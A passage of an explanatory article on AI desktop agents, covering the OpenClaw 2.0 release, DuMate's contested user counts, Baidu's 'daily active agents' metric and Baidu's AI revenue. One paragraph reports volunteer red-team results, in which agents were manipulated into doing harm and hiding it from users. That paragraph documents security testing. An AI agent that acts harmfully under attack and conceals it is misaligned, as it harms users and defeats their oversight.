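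Steinberger was tired of OpenClaw too. He said on a podcast in August that he now had two jobs and had started using it less. He spent his days fixing bugs, dealing with security incidents and answering users instead of adding features. He also had to manage AI-written code changes, which contributors were submitting hundreds at a time.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 repaired

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 on 31 August. It contained more than 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The developers had planned only to simplify installation and rebuild the browser page, but then found that a version for non-technical users also needed new systems for memory, permissions and passwords.

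| Complaint about the old version | Change in 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Difficult setup | The installer finds existing AI accounts and models, and the program opens in a chat |
| Lost context | The agent can recall earlier conversations and tidies its long-term notes in the background |
| Exposed passwords | The user types a password into a masked box, and it never reaches the chat or the model |
| Open servers | The program blocks changes that would put it on the public internet without a login |
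| Tied to one machine | A task can start on a laptop and continue on a rented server |

The developers also published the results of 272,000 attempted attacks by volunteers in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, so the success rates exclude harm the user could see. The rate was 0.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. At 0.5 percent, an attacker who tries 200 times would succeed about once on average.

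The update addressed most of the technical complaints but did not give people a reason to use an agent every day. 字母AI points out that competing products already had most of its features. Existing users also had to repair old settings and plugins after upgrading. There are no good figures yet on whether the update brought users back.

### DuMate's jump in July

DuMate had 6.74 million desktop users in July, second to Tencent's WorkBuddy with 11.15 million, according to AI产品榜, a Chinese ranking of AI products. DoNews reports that DuMate grew 1,064 percent from June and WorkBuddy 304 percent, so DuMate must have had about 580,000 users in June and WorkBuddy about 2.8 million. In July, the two together had about 60 percent of a market of just over 30 million users, according to 东方财富网's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万 WorkBuddy与百度搭子名列前二* (2026).

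It is unclear how AI产品榜 counts a user. The number could include anyone whose computer opened the program once, even if it started automatically and the owner closed it. Two other research companies, Xsignal and QuestMobile, have published their own counts:

| Source | Month | DuMate | WorkBuddy | Alibaba's Qwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI产品榜, desktop only | June | 0.58 million* | 2.76 million* | Not given |
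| AI产品榜, desktop only | July | 6.74 million | 11.15 million | Not given |
| Xsignal | July | 2.59 million* | 6.58 million* | 0.31 million* |
| Xsignal | August | 7.88 million | 11.37 million | 1.22 million |
| QuestMobile | September | 9.77 million | 32.35 million | 7.91 million |
| QuestMobile | October | Not in the top three | 36.67 million | 46.71 million |

*Calculated from the published growth rate.

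The Xsignal figures come from *AI应用月报* (2026), a monthly report that 新京报 publishes with Xsignal. Its July figure for DuMate is less than half of AI产品榜's, so the table does not show a single growth curve. Estimates of the market's size also differ, with Xsignal counting 21 million users of AI office apps in August and QuestMobile counting 142 million in September, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026).

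QuestMobile reported that DuMate's users grew by 1,567.5 percent in a quarter. If it compared September with June, DuMate had about 586,000 users in June, almost the same as the figure from AI产品榜. DuMate grew very fast over the summer, but it is uncertain how much of the growth came in July.

There is no good public explanation for the jump. Baidu released a large upgrade and the enterprise edition on 10 July, which probably helped. The suite for online creators brought in some people, but they made up only 15 percent of users after four weeks, or about a million people if the total was 6.74 million. WorkBuddy also quadrupled in July, so the cause must lie partly outside Baidu. Large companies were subsidising their office agents at the time, although 字母AI does not say that Baidu was one of them. Baidu could also have offered DuMate to users of its other desktop programs, such as its file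 storage service, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Xsignal's usage figures suggest that many of DuMate's new users were only trying it out. In August, the average user opened DuMate 4.7 times and spent a total of 2.5 minutes in it, or about 32 seconds per visit. WorkBuddy's users averaged 19.5 visits and 20.2 minutes. WorkBuddy had less than one and a half times as many users as DuMate, but they spent almost 12 times as long in it overall. Time in the app is an imperfect measure because an agent can work while its window is closed, but this is true of WorkBuddy too, and 32 seconds is barely enough to describe a complicated job.

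DuMate had lost its second place by October, when Qwen Office, WorkBuddy and ByteDance's Doubao Work had the most users. Doubao Work was third with 19.26 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026), so DuMate had fewer than that, though it may still have been growing. The whole market had reached 193 million users, up 84.4 percent since July, 叶 (2026) reports in *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%*.

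Qwen Office grew almost sixfold between September and October, probably largely because of promotion or because Alibaba put the product inside an app that people already had. If so, a company with a popular app can overtake DuMate in a month without building a better agent.

### Baidu's own figures

Baidu's data describe much more serious use. In August the company told 陈 that:

- 60 percent of tasks involved at least three steps, such as searching, analysing, writing and formatting
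- 86 percent had a clear purpose, such as a report to submit or a document for a client
- 95 percent of users went on to download, edit, share or publish what DuMate produced
- DuMate completed more than 90 percent of its tasks
- people asked it 60 times as many questions a day as in March.

Baidu did not publish its definitions or the number of tasks behind these percentages. The percentages could still be consistent with Xsignal's data if a small group of regular users assigned most of DuMate's tasks. Someone who opened the program once without assigning a task would count as a monthly user but would not affect the task statistics. The completion rate is the least informative of the five figures because Baidu does not say who decided that a task was complete.

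Shen Dou also said in late August that the number of users had grown by nearly nine times in the past month. No outside count shows similar growth for August, so he was probably describing July. The 150 updates he counted reflect the work of Baidu's developers more than the value of the product. Shen said that rapid growth showed demand, but that the quality of the results would decide whether people stayed. Baidu has not released the share of July's new users who were still giving DuMate tasks in October, which would be the best test of whether they stayed.

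### Daily active agents

Since May, Robin Li has preferred to measure daily active agents, the number of agents that work for people and deliver results on a given day. 环球网 reports his forecast that the world could eventually have more than 10 billion daily active agents.

The measure has a sensible purpose. Companies often boast about how many tokens their customers use, but an agent that goes round in circles for an hour uses plenty of tokens and achieves nothing. In November, Li told an audience that business leaders kept asking him why their token bills rose while their revenue did not. Counting users can understate how much work agents do, because a manager with 20 busy agents counts as one user.

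Li's measure would reward companies for creating many agents, whether or not they were needed. If an office replaced one agent that writes ten reports a day with ten agents that each write one, its daily active agents would rise tenfold, but it would still produce ten reports. An agent that sends out a daily news summary nobody reads might also count. The count depends largely on what "deliver results" means, and Li did not say who would check that agents had delivered them.

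It would also suit Baidu better than a count of chatbot users, because Baidu can supply agents, models and servers to businesses that each run thousands of agents.

According to a sponsored article on 财新网, the number of daily active agents in Baidu's own workplace rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, while the useful tasks they completed rose from about 84,000 a week to more than a million. Weekly tasks per agent therefore rose from about 17 to 27. The article does not define a useful task. There is no comparable figure for Baidu's customers or for DuMate.

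### Where agents appear in Baidu's accounts

Baidu first reported its AI revenue as a separate figure for the third quarter of 2025, when it came to almost 10 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI revenue grows over 50%* (2025). A year later it was 13.2 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion). This was 53 percent of what Baidu calls its general business, which leaves out the video service iQiyi, and the third quarter in a row above half. 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) gives the three parts:

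| Category | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 8.2 billion yuan | Up 94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 billion yuan | Flat |
| AI-native marketing | 2.4 billion yuan | Down 15% |

None of these revenue categories shows what Baidu earns from agents. DuMate is counted under AI applications, together with the document library Wenku, the file storage service and Famou, and Baidu gives no separate revenue for it, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). AI-native marketing includes agents and digital humans that businesses use for selling. It is the only category with agents among its main products, and its revenue fell, after growing 262 percent a year earlier.

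Revenue from AI applications rose about 1 percent from the previous quarter, or roughly 26 million yuan. If revenue from the other products in the category stayed the same, DuMate brought in that increase while gaining some nine million users, which is less than 3 yuan per new user. The figure could be higher if revenue from the older products fell. But because the category barely grew, DuMate is unlikely to have added much revenue, and most of its users probably paid nothing.

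Agents may have earned more for the cloud business. Revenue from outside customers who buy tokens through Qianfan rose 1,159 percent from a year earlier. Agents, including those built by other companies, probably account for some of this. Baidu does not give the amount in yuan, so the revenue could still be small if it started from a very small base. Baidu also doesn't separate agents from chatbots and other programs that use the same models.

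Much of the cloud growth came from renting out AI chips, which customers use to train models as well as to run them. Revenue from these rentals rose by 191 percent. Total cloud infrastructure revenue rose by about 4 billion yuan from a year earlier, while all of Baidu's AI revenue rose by only 3.6 billion. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) therefore attributes all of the growth in AI revenue to the cloud, and contrasts this with Li's view that applications will earn more than computing power or tokens in the long run.

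Advertising revenue in the third quarter fell by 22 percent from a year earlier, or about 3.4 billion yuan, to 11.9 billion yuan. The drop was larger than the quarterly revenue of the whole AI applications category. Baidu blamed the decline on the economy, competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. Its main app had 604 million monthly users in September, about 100 million fewer than a year earlier. Total revenue fell by 1 percent to 30.8 billion yuan, and net profit was 1.4 billion, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). On 17 November, the day after the results, Baidu's shares fell by more than 7 percent in Hong Kong to a record low of HK$69.7.
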